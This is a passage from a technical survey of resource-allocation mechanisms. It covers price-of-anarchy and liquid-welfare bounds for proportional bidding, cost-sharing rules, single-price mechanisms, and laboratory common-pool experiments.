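The first results compared the ordinary surplus at equilibrium with the best possible liquid welfare. Later ones use liquid welfare on both sides, which is a stricter test:

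| | Equilibria | Measure at equilibrium | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Syrgkanis and Tardos | Coarse-correlated and Bayes-Nash | Surplus | 0.268 |
| *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* | Coarse-correlated and Bayes-Nash | Surplus | 0.500 |
| *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations* | Coarse-correlated and Bayes-Nash | Liquid welfare | 0.360 |
| *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* | Coarse-correlated and Bayes-Nash | Liquid welfare | 0.382 |
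| Caragiannis and Voudouris | Pure | Liquid welfare | 0.500 |

(All of these apply to one resource and concave valuations, and some of them extend further.)

The last figure is exact. Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017), in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*, first identify the worst game. One user has a linear valuation and no budget limit. All the others spend their whole budgets, and their values already reach those budgets with none of the resource, so giving them more adds nothing to liquid welfare, although they still want it.

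Let $x$ be the unlimited user's share, and choose the unit of money so that payments add up to 1. The others pay $1 - x$, which is also their liquid welfare. The unlimited user's equilibrium condition gives its valuation a slope of $1/(1-x)$, and the optimum gives it the whole resource. Hence

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{(1-x) + \dfrac{x}{1-x}}{(1-x) + \dfrac{1}{1-x}} = 1 - \frac{1-x}{1 + (1-x)^2}.$$

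This approaches $1/2$ as $x$ goes to zero.

A low ratio for liquid welfare doesn't always mean that users did badly. In an example from *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, user 1 values a unit at 1 and user 2 values it at 0.1. User 1's budget is 0.083, which is what it would bid without a budget, so the budget doesn't change either user's behaviour. User 1 gets $10/11$ of the resource and the surplus is 92% of the maximum. But liquid welfare is only 53% of its maximum, because user 1's value is capped at 0.083 and most of its share therefore adds nothing to the total.

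Caragiannis and Voudouris also prove that no mechanism can guarantee more than $n/(2n-1)$ of the optimal liquid welfare with $n$ users, unless it knows their budgets. Suppose that $n$ users each value a unit at 1 and have no budget limit, and that user $i$ gets $d_i$ at equilibrium. Some user gets $1/n$ or less. Now suppose that every other user $i$ has a budget of $d_i$ and values each amount, including zero, at $d_i$ more than before. The added constant doesn't affect anyone's choices, and all of them can still afford their payments, so the equilibrium stays the same. Its liquid welfare is 1. But the users with budgets now have values equal to those budgets even if they get nothing, so giving the whole resource to the user without a budget limit would yield at least $2 - 1/n$. Even a mechanism that knows every budget can't guarantee more than $3/4$.

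Proportional bidding is therefore close to the best possible rule for many users with budgets, but not for users without budgets. A rule by Sanghavi and Hajek loses at most an eighth of the surplus for two users without budgets, but guarantees only a third of the liquid welfare when they have budgets. For two users with budgets, Caragiannis and Voudouris design one rule that guarantees 56% of the liquid welfare and another that guarantees 65%, just below the limit of two thirds.

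*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* presents a family of single-price rules that can get as close as desired to full efficiency when users have no budget limits. It leaves the liquid welfare of these rules to future work. The argument about identical users applies to them too, so with many users and unknown budgets they can't guarantee much more than half of the optimal liquid welfare.

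## Can a different rule remove the loss?

When supply has a smooth convex cost, a supplier can remove the loss by charging each user for the cost that its use adds. Users then pay different prices per unit, and the supplier collects more than it spends. When supply is fixed, the single-price rules from 2026 mentioned earlier guarantee more than the three quarters of the surplus that users keep under proportional bidding. A theorem seemed to show that no single price could do this, but these rules don't satisfy one of its conditions.

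### Charging users for the cost they add

Under incremental cost sharing, user $i$ pays $C(X) - C(X - x_i)$. This is the cost that would disappear if the user left and everyone else kept their amounts. Its payoff is

$$U_i(x_i) - C(X) + C(X - x_i).$$

The last term depends only on what the others take, so at equilibrium $U_i'(x_i) = C'(X)$ for a user who takes a positive amount and $U_i'(0) \le C'(X)$ for a user who takes nothing. These are exactly the conditions for the optimum, so every equilibrium is optimal. Harks and Miller prove that this also holds in networks where each link charges separately.

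The cost has to be differentiable. Suppose the first unit is free, every further unit costs 10, and two users value each unit at 1 and 0.1 respectively. If the second user holds the whole free unit, it pays nothing and has no reason to give any up. The first user would have to pay 10 per unit, so it takes nothing. This equilibrium has a surplus of 0.1, while the optimal surplus is 1.

To see what the supplier gives up, suppose three users take 1, 2 and 3 units and the cost is $X^2$, so that supplying all 6 units costs 36. (The rules in the last two rows come later in this section.)

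| What each user pays | Takes 1 | Takes 2 | Takes 3 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average cost | 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| Marginal cost | 12 | 24 | 36 | 72 |
| Incremental | 11 | 20 | 27 | 58 |
| Incremental with rebates | −1 | 14 | 23 | 36 |
| Serial | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The incremental rule has no common price, since the three users pay 11, 10 and 9 per unit. It treats equals equally, because two users who take the same amount pay the same. But it collects 58 to cover a cost of 36, because it charges every user as if their units were added last, and with a convex cost the last units are the most expensive.

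The excess matters only if we count users' payoffs alone, as Moulin does. In the earlier example with ten identical users, the incremental rule has an equilibrium in which each user takes 0.05 and the surplus is the full 0.25, but the users keep only 0.025 of this and the supplier keeps 0.225. By Moulin's measure, this equilibrium achieves a tenth of the optimum, and both average-cost and marginal-cost pricing do better.

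### Giving the money back

The supplier can return the excess to the users without changing their incentives if each user's rebate depends only on what the others take. In the three-user example, the excess is $X^2 - \sum_i x_i^2$, or twice the sum of the products $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$. Each product leaves out one user, so the supplier can give that user a rebate of twice the product. The rebates are 12, 6 and 4, which add up to the excess of 22.

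Every equilibrium is still optimal, and the budget balances exactly. But the first user now receives 1 for taking a unit. Even a user who took nothing would get a rebate, so people would have a reason to sign up for a resource they didn't need. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden credit Moulin with using such subsidies to remove the loss for quadratic costs, but exclude subsidies from their own analysis.

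This doesn't work with two users, because the excess is $2x_1x_2$ and a user's rebate may not depend on that user's own amount. This failure is consistent with Moulin's condition above that exact balance and full efficiency require a cost of degree at most $n-1$.

### Serial cost sharing

The serial rule, described earlier for two users, balances the budget without subsidies. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, give the general formula, which works as follows in the three-user example:

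1. If all three users took 1 unit, the cost would be 9. Each user pays a third of this, which is 3.
2. If the two larger users then went up to 2 units each, the cost would rise from 9 to 25. They split the increase of 16, so each has now paid 11.
3. The largest user goes up to 3 units, which raises the cost from 25 to 36. It pays this increase alone, for a total of 22.

The smallest user pays 3 however much the others take beyond 1 unit. This protects small users from large ones, but small users then don't face the full cost of taking more. For a very small increase, the three users pay 6, 10 and 12 per unit, while the marginal cost of supply is 12, so only the largest user has the right incentive.

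As noted earlier, the total is still optimal when valuations are linear, so the whole loss comes from dividing it wrongly. We can find the worst case in the same way as for average-cost pricing. Let the amounts be $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$. The slopes of the users' valuations at equilibrium are

$$a_1 = 6x_1, \qquad a_2 = 2x_1 + 4x_2, \qquad a_3 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3.$$

Multiplying each slope by the user's amount, adding up and subtracting the cost $X^2$ leaves a surplus of $5x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 + x_3^2$. The optimum gives everything to user 3 and has a surplus of $a_3^2/4 = X^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

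$$X^2 \le \left(\frac15 + \frac13 + 1\right)\left(5x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 + x_3^2\right),$$

so users keep at least $15/23$ of the surplus, about 65%. For $n$ users and quadratic costs, the worst ratio is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac13 + \frac15 + \dots + \frac{1}{2n-1}}.$$

Moulin established this formula in *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing*. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden give a single proof that covers serial sharing, average-cost pricing and every mixture of the two. A mixture is easy to run with two queues, one that serves packets in order of arrival and one that uses the serial rule, by sending each arriving packet to one of them at random.

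| Users | Average cost | Serial | Best mixture | Marginal cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.652 | 0.687 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.469 | 0.481 | 0.686 |
| 40 | 0.093 | 0.354 | 0.358 | 0.672 |

With two users, the best mixture is pure average-cost pricing, and it moves toward the serial rule as the number of users $n$ grows. The serial rule's guarantee falls to zero as $n$ grows, but very slowly, eventually like $2/\ln n$. Marginal-cost pricing does better with three or more users, though it lets the supplier keep a profit.

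For other costs, Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden solve the case of two users. The larger user stops where one more unit is worth $C'(X)$ to it, and the smaller user stops at $C'(2x_1)$, so the loss is

$$x_1\big(C'(X) - C'(2x_1)\big) = \tfrac12\,y\,\big(C'(X) - C'(y)\big), \qquad y = 2x_1.$$

The product $y\,(C'(X) - C'(y))$ is the area of a rectangle that fits between the marginal cost curve and a horizontal line at $C'(X)$. The total area between the curve and the line is the optimal surplus, so two users never lose more than half. The same rectangle appears in Pigou's classic traffic example, where drivers choose between a road that slows down as it fills and a road with a constant travel time. They all take the first road, and the rectangle's area is the time they could save if only $y$ of the traffic took that road and the rest took the second.

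### A slightly lower single price

A supplier that insists on a single price but may keep a profit can do slightly better than with marginal-cost pricing. In *Design of price mechanisms for network resource allocation via price of anarchy*, Chen and Zhang look for the best rule in a family that includes average-cost and marginal-cost pricing. Harks and Miller report that the best guarantee for straight-line marginal costs is 0.686, compared with $2/3$ for marginal-cost pricing.

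We can get this number by letting the marginal cost be $X$ and the price $\beta X$. Average-cost pricing is then $\beta = 1/2$ and marginal-cost pricing is $\beta = 1$. A user with a linear valuation stops at $a_i = \beta(X + x_i)$, and with shares $s_i$ as before,

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2\beta - 1 + 2\beta\sum_i s_i^2}{\beta^2(1 + s_1)^2}.$$

In the worst case there is again one large user and a crowd. Minimising over the large user's share gives

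$$\frac{4\beta - 2}{\beta(4\beta - 1)},$$

which is zero at $\beta = 1/2$ and $2/3$ at $\beta = 1$. It is largest at $\beta \approx 0.854$, where it equals $12 - 8\sqrt2 \approx 0.686$.

A price about 15% below marginal cost partly offsets the large user's restraint. But price-taking users would then take 17% too much and lose about 3% of the surplus, whereas they would lose none under marginal-cost pricing. The lower price is therefore a poor choice for a large population of small users who face a fixed cost curve.

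### Why three quarters looked like the limit

When supply is fixed, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, prove that proportional bidding has the best guarantee in a broad class of single-price mechanisms. Johari had already given the theorem in his thesis. In this class, each user sends one number $\theta$, which selects a demand curve $D(p, \theta)$ from a family that the supplier has fixed in advance. The supplier then finds the price at which the demands add up to the capacity. Under the proportional mechanism, $D(p,\theta) = \theta/p$. The theorem requires the following:

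- The demand curves are differentiable and never negative.
- Unless every user sends zero, exactly one price makes the demands add up to the capacity, and everyone pays that price.
- A price-taking user's payoff is concave in its own number, for every valuation.
- A price-anticipating user's payoff is also concave in its own number, for every valuation.
- Whatever the valuations, price-taking users have an equilibrium that is optimal.

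Under these conditions, no mechanism can guarantee more than $3/4$, and only the proportional mechanism reaches that bound (up to a constant factor in the bids). Johari also proves that the condition on price-taking users' payoffs isn't needed if the mechanism has to work for every capacity.

In the proof, a price-taking user who values each unit at $a$ has payoff $(a-p)\,D(p,\theta)$, which must be concave in $\theta$ whether $a$ is above or below $p$. So $D$ must be both concave and convex in $\theta$, which makes it a straight line. The line must start at zero, because otherwise a user could not ask for the small amounts that some optimal divisions require.

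Demand is therefore proportional to $\theta$ at any given price, and every mechanism in the class divides the resource in proportion to the users' numbers. The mechanisms can differ only in how they set the price. With a capacity of 1, the price is an increasing function $\Phi(T)$ of the sum $T$ of these numbers. Payoffs must stay concave even for users who care very little about the resource, so each user's payment must be convex in its own number, which requires $\Phi$ to be convex.

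Let $e = T\,\Phi'(T)/\Phi(T)$ be the percentage by which the price rises when $T$ rises by 1%. A price-anticipating user with share $x_i$ stops when

$$U_i'(x_i) = p\left(1 + e\,\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\right).$$

The larger $e$ is, the sooner a large user stops. A convex $\Phi$ that starts at zero can't have $e$ below 1, and the proportional mechanism has $e = 1$ everywhere. A price of $T^2$ would raise $e$ to 2 and lower the guarantee to about 0.657.

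Johari and Tsitsiklis conclude that when the supplier has little freedom in setting prices, limiting what bidders can express, for example to a single number, may improve the guarantee. A user who could submit any demand curve would have more ways to influence the price.

Johari's thesis also contains a hint that the single price itself is not the obstacle. In a mechanism for two users, the first pays $\theta_1 - \gamma\theta_2$ and the second pays $\theta_2 - \gamma\theta_1$ (or zero, if the difference is negative), where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. They then share the resource in proportion to their payments, so both pay the same price per unit. At equilibrium, each user with part of the resource has

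$$U_i'(x_i)\big(1 - (1-\gamma)\,x_i\big) = \mu,$$

with the same $\mu$ for both. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the factor that makes large users hold back disappears. With linear valuations, the largest possible loss is 17% at $\gamma = 0$, which is proportional bidding, 7% at $\gamma = 1/2$ and 1.3% at $\gamma = 0.9$. The mechanism falls outside the theorem because each user's demand depends on the other's number, and because payoffs are not always concave. Unfortunately, Johari's proof works only for two users.

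### Different prices for different users

Suppliers who can charge users different prices can choose from more rules. Under Sanghavi and Hajek's rule, users still pay what they bid, but the supplier divides the resource using a more general function of the bids. According to Johari, this limits the loss to 13%.

Maheswaran and Başar keep the proportional division and change the payment. If the others' bids add up to $B$, a user who bids $\theta$ pays

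$$B\int_0^{\theta} \frac{g(t + B)}{(t+B)^2}\,dt,$$

where $g$ is any increasing function. The formula looks arbitrary, but it does one simple thing. A slightly higher bid raises the user's share at the rate $B/(\theta+B)^2$ and its payment at $g(\theta+B)$ times this rate. So one more unit costs every user $g(\theta + B)$, and since $\theta + B$ is the sum of all bids, this is the same amount for everyone. All users with a positive share stop when another unit is worth the same to them, which is the condition for an optimal division. The equilibrium is unique and there is no loss.

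For $g(t) = t$, the average price a user pays per unit falls as their share grows. A user with a tenth of the resource pays about 95% of the marginal price per unit, a user with half pays 69%, and a user with nine tenths pays 26%. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* argues that the payment rule is too complex and that a common unit price matters for fairness and regulation.

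The best-known efficient mechanism is VCG, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each user reports its entire valuation, the supplier chooses the division that maximizes total reported value, and each user pays the amount by which its presence reduces the others' reported value. No user can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. However, reporting a valuation is difficult because it is a curve, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe.

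Johari and Tsitsiklis, and independently Yang and Hajek, combined VCG payments with one-number bids. Each user sends a number $\theta_i$, and the supplier treats $\theta_i f(x)$ as the user's valuation of an amount $x$, where $f$ is a fixed concave function such as $\sqrt x$. An efficient equilibrium always exists, but other equilibria can be very inefficient. In the efficient one, each user chooses $\theta_i$ so that $\theta_i f(x)$ has the same slope as its true valuation at the optimal division.

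Suppose user 1 values a unit at 1, user 2 values it at 0.01, and $f(x) = \sqrt x$. If user 1 bids 0 and user 2 bids 2, user 2 gets the whole resource and pays nothing, because user 1 has reported no value for it. To get a share $x$, user 1 would have to pay for user 2's reported loss of $2(1 - \sqrt{1-x})$. This is at least $x$, which is what the share is worth to user 1. Neither user can gain by changing its bid, so this is an equilibrium, and it loses 99% of the surplus. Exchanging the two bids gives another equilibrium, which is optimal. Full VCG has similar bad equilibria, but users can avoid them by reporting their true valuations. With one-number bids, a user usually can't report its true valuation, and its best bid depends on what the others do.

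### A single price with a small loss

*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* also starts from one-number bids and stand-in valuations, but it charges everyone the same price. The supplier chooses a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and treats user $i$'s valuation as

$$\theta_i\,\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

It divides the resource so as to maximise the sum of these stand-in valuations. At the best division, the next unit has the same stand-in value for everyone, and this value becomes the price $p$. So $\theta_i x_i^{-\alpha} = p$, and since the shares add up to 1,

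$$x_i = \frac{\theta_i^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_j \theta_j^{1/\alpha}}, \qquad p = \left(\sum_j \theta_j^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

User $i$ pays $p\,x_i$. At $\alpha = 1$, the stand-in valuation is a logarithm and the rule is the proportional mechanism. A smaller $\alpha$ magnifies the effect of differences between bids on the shares. For example, bids of 2 and 1 give shares of $2/3$ and $1/3$ at $\alpha = 1$, but $4/5$ and $1/5$ at $\alpha = 1/2$.

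It is easier to work with the rescaled bids $s_i = \theta_i^{1/\alpha}$ and their sum $S$. Then $x_i = s_i/S$ and $p = S^\alpha$, so the price rises by only about $\alpha$ percent when the sum rises by 1%. Differentiating the payoff gives the equilibrium condition

$$U_i'(x_i) = p\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}\right).$$

A user with half the resource stops when another unit is worth twice the price at $\alpha = 1$, 1.25 times the price at $\alpha = 0.25$, and 1.01 times the price at $\alpha = 0.01$. Large users still hold back, but less as $\alpha$ falls.

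The bound follows in a few lines. As before, linear valuations are the worst case. Let the top user value a unit at 1 and have the share $x$. The optimal surplus is then 1. By the equilibrium condition, the price is

$$p = \frac{1-x}{1 - x + \alpha x},$$

and every other user with a positive share values a unit at $p$ or more. The others hold $1-x$ between them, and each of these units would be worth at most $1-p$ more to the top user. The loss is therefore at most

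$$(1-x)(1-p) = \frac{\alpha x(1-x)}{1-x+\alpha x} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\alpha x} + \dfrac{1}{1-x}}.$$

The denominator on the right is smallest at $x = 1/(1+\sqrt\alpha)$, where it equals $(1 + 1/\sqrt\alpha)^2$. So the loss never exceeds $\alpha/(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$, and

$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2} = \frac{1 + 2\sqrt\alpha}{(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2}.$$

The bound is tight. In the worst case the others are a crowd of very small users, and the price equals both the top user's share and the crowd's value per unit:

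| $\alpha$ | Top user's share | Crowd's value per unit | Worst ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.992 |

### Who gains from a smaller $\alpha$

Under proportional bidding, the supplier's revenue can fall far below what price-taking users would pay. A smaller $\alpha$ also reduces this shortfall. The paper compares the revenue with that of VCG, which for linear valuations is the second-highest value per unit, $a_2$. The user with this value has at most half the resource, so its equilibrium condition gives $a_2 \le p(1+\alpha)$. The revenue $p$ is therefore at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of VCG's, which is half at $\alpha = 1$, 80% at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 99% at $\alpha = 0.01$.

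The paper proves the same guarantee for two users with any concave valuations. For $n$ users with identical concave valuations, the fraction is at least $(n-1)/(n-1+\alpha)$.

Here is what happens in the earlier two-user game that was the worst case for proportional bidding, where the users value a unit at 1 and 0.414:

| | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First user's share | 0.707 | 0.858 | 0.993 |
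| Supplier's revenue | 0.293 | 0.398 | 0.414 |
| First user's payoff | 0.500 | 0.517 | 0.582 |
| Second user's payoff | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Surplus | 0.828 | 0.917 | 0.996 |

The supplier and the first user both gain, and the second user loses the little it had. Revenue still can't exceed the second-highest value, because nobody pays more for a unit than it is worth to them, and the price is too low to keep the second user out. With values of 1 and 0.01, the supplier earns at most 0.01 for any $\alpha$.

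### Why the theorem does not rule this out

The new mechanism has a single price and one-number bids and guarantees more than $3/4$, so it must break one of the theorem's conditions, and we can check which. In terms of the rescaled bids, a user's demand curve is $D(p, s) = s/p^{1/\alpha}$, which is smooth and never negative. Exactly one price clears the market. Demand is proportional to $s$, so a price-taking user's payoff is concave. Price-taking users can reach the optimum because each can ask for any amount at the going price.

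That leaves the payoff of a price-anticipating user. If the others' rescaled bids add up to $B$, the user pays

$$\frac{s}{(s+B)^{1-\alpha}}.$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, this payment is concave in $s$, but the theorem requires it to be convex. For example, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $B = 1$, raising $s$ from 0 to 3 adds 1.5 to the payment, while raising it from 3 to 8 adds only 1.17. A user who cares little about the resource then has a payoff that is convex over some range of bids. In the theorem's terms, $e$ equals $\alpha$, but payoffs can be concave only if $e$ is at least 1.

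Changing the scale of the bids again wouldn't help. It would leave the equilibria unchanged, so if some scale satisfied both concavity conditions, the theorem would limit the guarantee to $3/4$.

Equilibria still exist, because each payoff has a single peak. Its slope in $s$ has the same sign as

$$B\,U_i'(x_i) - (s+B)^\alpha(\alpha s + B).$$

As $s$ grows, the first term never rises, because $U_i$ is concave, while the second term rises steadily. The payoff therefore never rises again once it starts to fall, and the user's best bid is the point where its slope is zero. The argument with altered valuations that works for proportional bidding also shows that the equilibrium is unique if valuations are increasing and differentiable.

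Johari had already called his conditions debatable and explained that concavity mainly makes equilibria easy to find. I think the theorem is still informative because it shows what a better single-price rule has to give up.

However, the proof that users never randomise under proportional bidding on a single resource relies on strictly concave payoffs, so it doesn't carry over to $\alpha < 1$. The new guarantee covers only pure equilibria with known valuations, and the paper leaves more general supply constraints, such as those of a network, to future work.

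A very small $\alpha$ also creates a practical problem, because small mistakes in bidding would move most of the resource. At $\alpha = 0.01$, shares are proportional to the hundredth power of the bids, so a user who bids 1% more than another gets 2.7 times as much.

(As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the mechanism approaches the first-price auction mentioned earlier. The paper's example for that auction's price of anarchy of $n/2$ is not an equilibrium, however. Each user there needs only $1/n$ of the resource, which is worth 1 to it. Two users bid 1 and take half each, while the rest bid nothing. With three or more users, a third who also bid 1 would get a third of the resource, worth 1 to it, for a payment of $1/3$.)

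### Simulated bidders

The paper also simulates users who learn to bid. Each user repeatedly chooses a bid between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01, using the Hedge algorithm, which shifts probability toward bids that would have done well in the past. With five users whose values are drawn at random from the same range, the most that any user could gain by changing its bid shrinks toward zero, which is consistent with play approaching the equilibrium.

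In this setting $\alpha$ makes almost no difference to the surplus. It matters much more when one user values the resource far more than the others. In these runs, the first user's value per unit is a random draw between 0.9 and 1, and everyone else's is between 0 and 0.1. With linear valuations, the average surplus is:

| Users | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
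|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.829 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 0.639 | 0.847 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.807 | 0.877 | 0.922 |

The optimum averages about 0.95. With ten users, a small $\alpha$ appears to recover nearly all of it, while proportional bidding ($\alpha = 1$) loses almost half, which is more than it can lose at an equilibrium. Proportional bidding guarantees at least $3/4$ of the optimal surplus at equilibrium, or at least 0.675 in every one of these games, so the users in the runs with five and ten users and $\alpha = 1$ had not reached an equilibrium.

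The size of the bidding steps may be part of the reason. At the equilibrium under proportional bidding, the price is at most 0.1 and the first user leaves at most a ninth of the resource to the others. All the small users together would then pay at most 0.011, or about one bidding step, so most of them could not bid as little as the equilibrium requires.

The averages may also come from only a few draws. When two users' values per unit are both uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal surplus averages $2/3$, but the paper reports an average of about 0.89 for every $\alpha$. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how much a smaller $\alpha$ improves the equilibrium. They do suggest that a smaller $\alpha$ can help while users are still learning. This may be because raising bids to a high power leaves very little of the resource to users who bid small amounts by mistake.

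## Do people and learning programs reach the predicted equilibrium?

In laboratory versions of the average-cost game, people who can't talk to each other overuse the resource as a group about as much as they would at equilibrium, and sometimes more, though hardly any of them individually choose the equilibrium amount. Groups that can talk sometimes come close to the optimum. In experiments that resemble proportional bidding, people bid too much, which costs them money but doesn't necessarily lower the surplus. Learning programs reach the equilibrium of proportional bidding with logarithmic valuations, as long as they all use the same learning rule.

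### Eight people and a shared pool

*Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990) tested the average-cost game on groups of eight people. In each round, each person divided 10 tokens, or 25 in some sessions, between a safe activity and a shared pool. Each token in the safe activity earned 5 cents. A pool of $X$ tokens paid $23X - 0.25X^2$ cents in total, shared in proportion to the tokens each person had put in. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) traces this design to Gordon's fishery model.

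A token in the pool earns $23 - 0.25X$ cents and gives up 5 cents elsewhere. Compared with keeping every token safe, person $i$ therefore gains

$$x_i\,(18 - 0.25X).$$

This is the payoff of a user who values each unit at 18 and pays the average cost of $C(X) = 0.25X^2$. At equilibrium $18 = 0.25(X + x_i)$, so each person puts in 8 tokens and the total is 64. At the optimum $18 = 0.5X$, so the total is 36. The efficiency ratio at any total is

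$$1 - \left(\frac{X - 36}{36}\right)^2,$$

which is $32/81$, or about 0.395, at the equilibrium. The earlier formula $4n/(n+1)^2$ gives the same number for $n = 8$. The endowment doesn't affect the prediction, because people can afford 8 tokens in either case.

The number of tokens each person held affected the results. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that groups whose members had 10 tokens each achieved an average ratio of 0.37, close to the prediction. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each achieved −0.03, so they earned slightly less than if they had never used the pool. Their results started far below the prediction and approached it only in later rounds. A 1995 replication by other researchers had very similar results.

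People didn't learn to use less with practice. *The Nature of Common Pool Resource Problems* describes 18 early sessions that used several payoff schedules. In those sessions, people new to the experiment achieved 42% of the optimum, and people who had played before achieved 30%.

Play looks more like the equilibrium in the final rounds, when repetition no longer gives anyone a reason to hold back. In *Appropriating the Commons*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) report final totals of 60, 63 and 70 tokens for the small endowment and 63, 64 and 78 for the large one, and call these very close to the equilibrium total of 64. The surplus varies much more than the total does, with a ratio of 0.56 at 60 tokens and −0.36 at 78.

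### Why people with more tokens did worse

The totals also don't show what individuals did. Few people put in 8 tokens, and in many sessions nobody did. Groups put in more and more tokens until returns collapsed, cut back until returns recovered, and then started again.

Swings like these lower the average surplus even if the average total matches the prediction, because a round with too many tokens loses more than a round with fewer tokens gains. Suppose everyone alternates between 6 and 10 tokens. The average is the predicted 8, but the average ratio is 0.198, half the predicted one. If everyone alternates between 5 and 11, the ratio falls to −0.05, close to what groups with the large endowment achieved. People with only 10 tokens can't swing that far.

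Participants told the experimenters that they put in more tokens if the pool had just paid more than 5 cents per token, and fewer if it had paid less. Some of those with 10 tokens put in all of them whenever the return was above 5 cents. This rule depends only on the average return, like the rule Gordon's fishermen use to decide whether to enter. People who follow it have no reason to stop adding tokens until the total reaches 72, where the pool pays exactly 5 cents per token and the surplus is zero. They therefore behave more like price-takers than like the price-anticipating users of the theory.

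More sophisticated users could do even worse. Suppose each person puts in the amount that would have earned the most given what the others did last round. This best response is 36 minus half of what the others put in. If everyone starts by putting in 7 tokens, the best response is 11.5. People who have only 10 tokens would put in all 10, after which the best response is 1, and then 10 again. People with 25 tokens would end up alternating between 0 and 25. The group overshoots because all eight people make the full correction at once. Real groups didn't swing this widely, but overshooting would explain why they never settled and why larger endowments made results worse.

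Ostrom describes simulations from 1997 in which Deadman programmed artificial users with rules of thumb like the participants'. The artificial users' returns rose and fell as the participants' had. They earned about as much as the equilibrium predicts with 10 tokens, but achieved close to none of the optimal surplus with 25.

### When people can talk or fine each other

In later sessions, people could meet to discuss what to do, although they still chose their amounts anonymously and nobody enforced their agreements. In other sessions, they could pay a small fee to fine someone else. Standard theory predicts that neither option changes anything. A promise doesn't alter anyone's payoff, and a selfish person has no reason to pay to fine someone in the last round or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round.

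Ostrom gives these average ratios:

| What people could do | Tokens each | Ratio | Ratio after fees and fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 10 | 0.34 | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | 0.99 | |
| Neither | 25 | 0.21 | |
| Fine each other | 25 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Talk once | 25 | 0.55 | |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 0.73 | |
| Talk once and fine each other | 25 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

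(The baselines of 0.34 and 0.21 come from a different set of results than the 0.37 and −0.03 above, so only the rows within the table are comparable.)

Talking helped more than fining. Without discussion, people used fines so freely that the fees and fines consumed most of the gain. Some people who had taken little were fined too, apparently in revenge by others who suspected them of imposing earlier fines. The last column may overstate this loss because it counts fines as money destroyed. If the fines went into a common fund, only the fees would reduce the surplus.

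The last row covers only the groups that chose to adopt fines, four out of six by Ostrom's count. The two groups that declined achieved 0.56, and 42% of their choices broke the agreed limit, compared with 4% in the groups that adopted fines. Part of this difference may come from the kind of group that votes for fines rather than from the fines themselves.

People with 25 tokens also had more to gain from breaking a promise. If everyone keeps to the optimum of 4.5 tokens, each person gains 40.5 cents. Someone who secretly puts in 10 tokens gains about 76 cents, and someone with enough tokens to put in 20 gains about 103 cents. When groups could talk before every round, people with the small endowment broke the agreement in 5% of their choices, and people with the large one did so in 13%.

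Talking does more than spread information. Ostrom describes an experiment by Moir in which the experimenter told people the best joint strategy, which changed their behaviour for one round. People who met face to face could also make promises and complain about those who broke them. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often worked, even though nobody knew who the person was.

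Falk and colleagues explain why the selfish prediction works in one setting and fails in another. In their model some people are selfish, while others dislike earning less than the rest of the group and, to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Suppose everyone puts in $x$ tokens. One more token brings a person $18 - 2.25x$ cents and costs each of the others $0.25x$ cents, so that person moves ahead of the others by $18 - 2x$ cents. If every cent of this lead feels like a loss of $\beta$ cents, the person refrains only if

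$$18 - 2.25x \;\le\; \beta\,(18 - 2x).$$

A group can stay at 4.5 tokens each only if all eight people have a $\beta$ of at least 0.875, which is a very strong dislike of being ahead. A selfish person has $\beta = 0$ and would not stop before 8, so a single one rules out any equilibrium in which everyone takes the same smaller amount. If a quarter of people are selfish, only one group in ten has no selfish members.

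Falk and colleagues show that fines give selfish people a reason to take less, because people who dislike falling behind are willing to pay to fine someone who took more. Talking can help a group coordinate on a better equilibrium if it has one. But Falk and colleagues estimate that few groups have one without fines, so promises and complaints probably matter too.

The average-cost bounds therefore suit users who can't talk, such as strangers on a network, better than a small group that meets regularly. Whether talking helps depends on the pricing rule. Under average-cost pricing, the users' combined payoff is the whole surplus, so a group that acts together will aim for the optimum. Under marginal-cost pricing, such a group would buy less to keep the price down, as a single large buyer would. In the earlier example with ten identical users, this would lower the ratio from 0.992 to 0.75.

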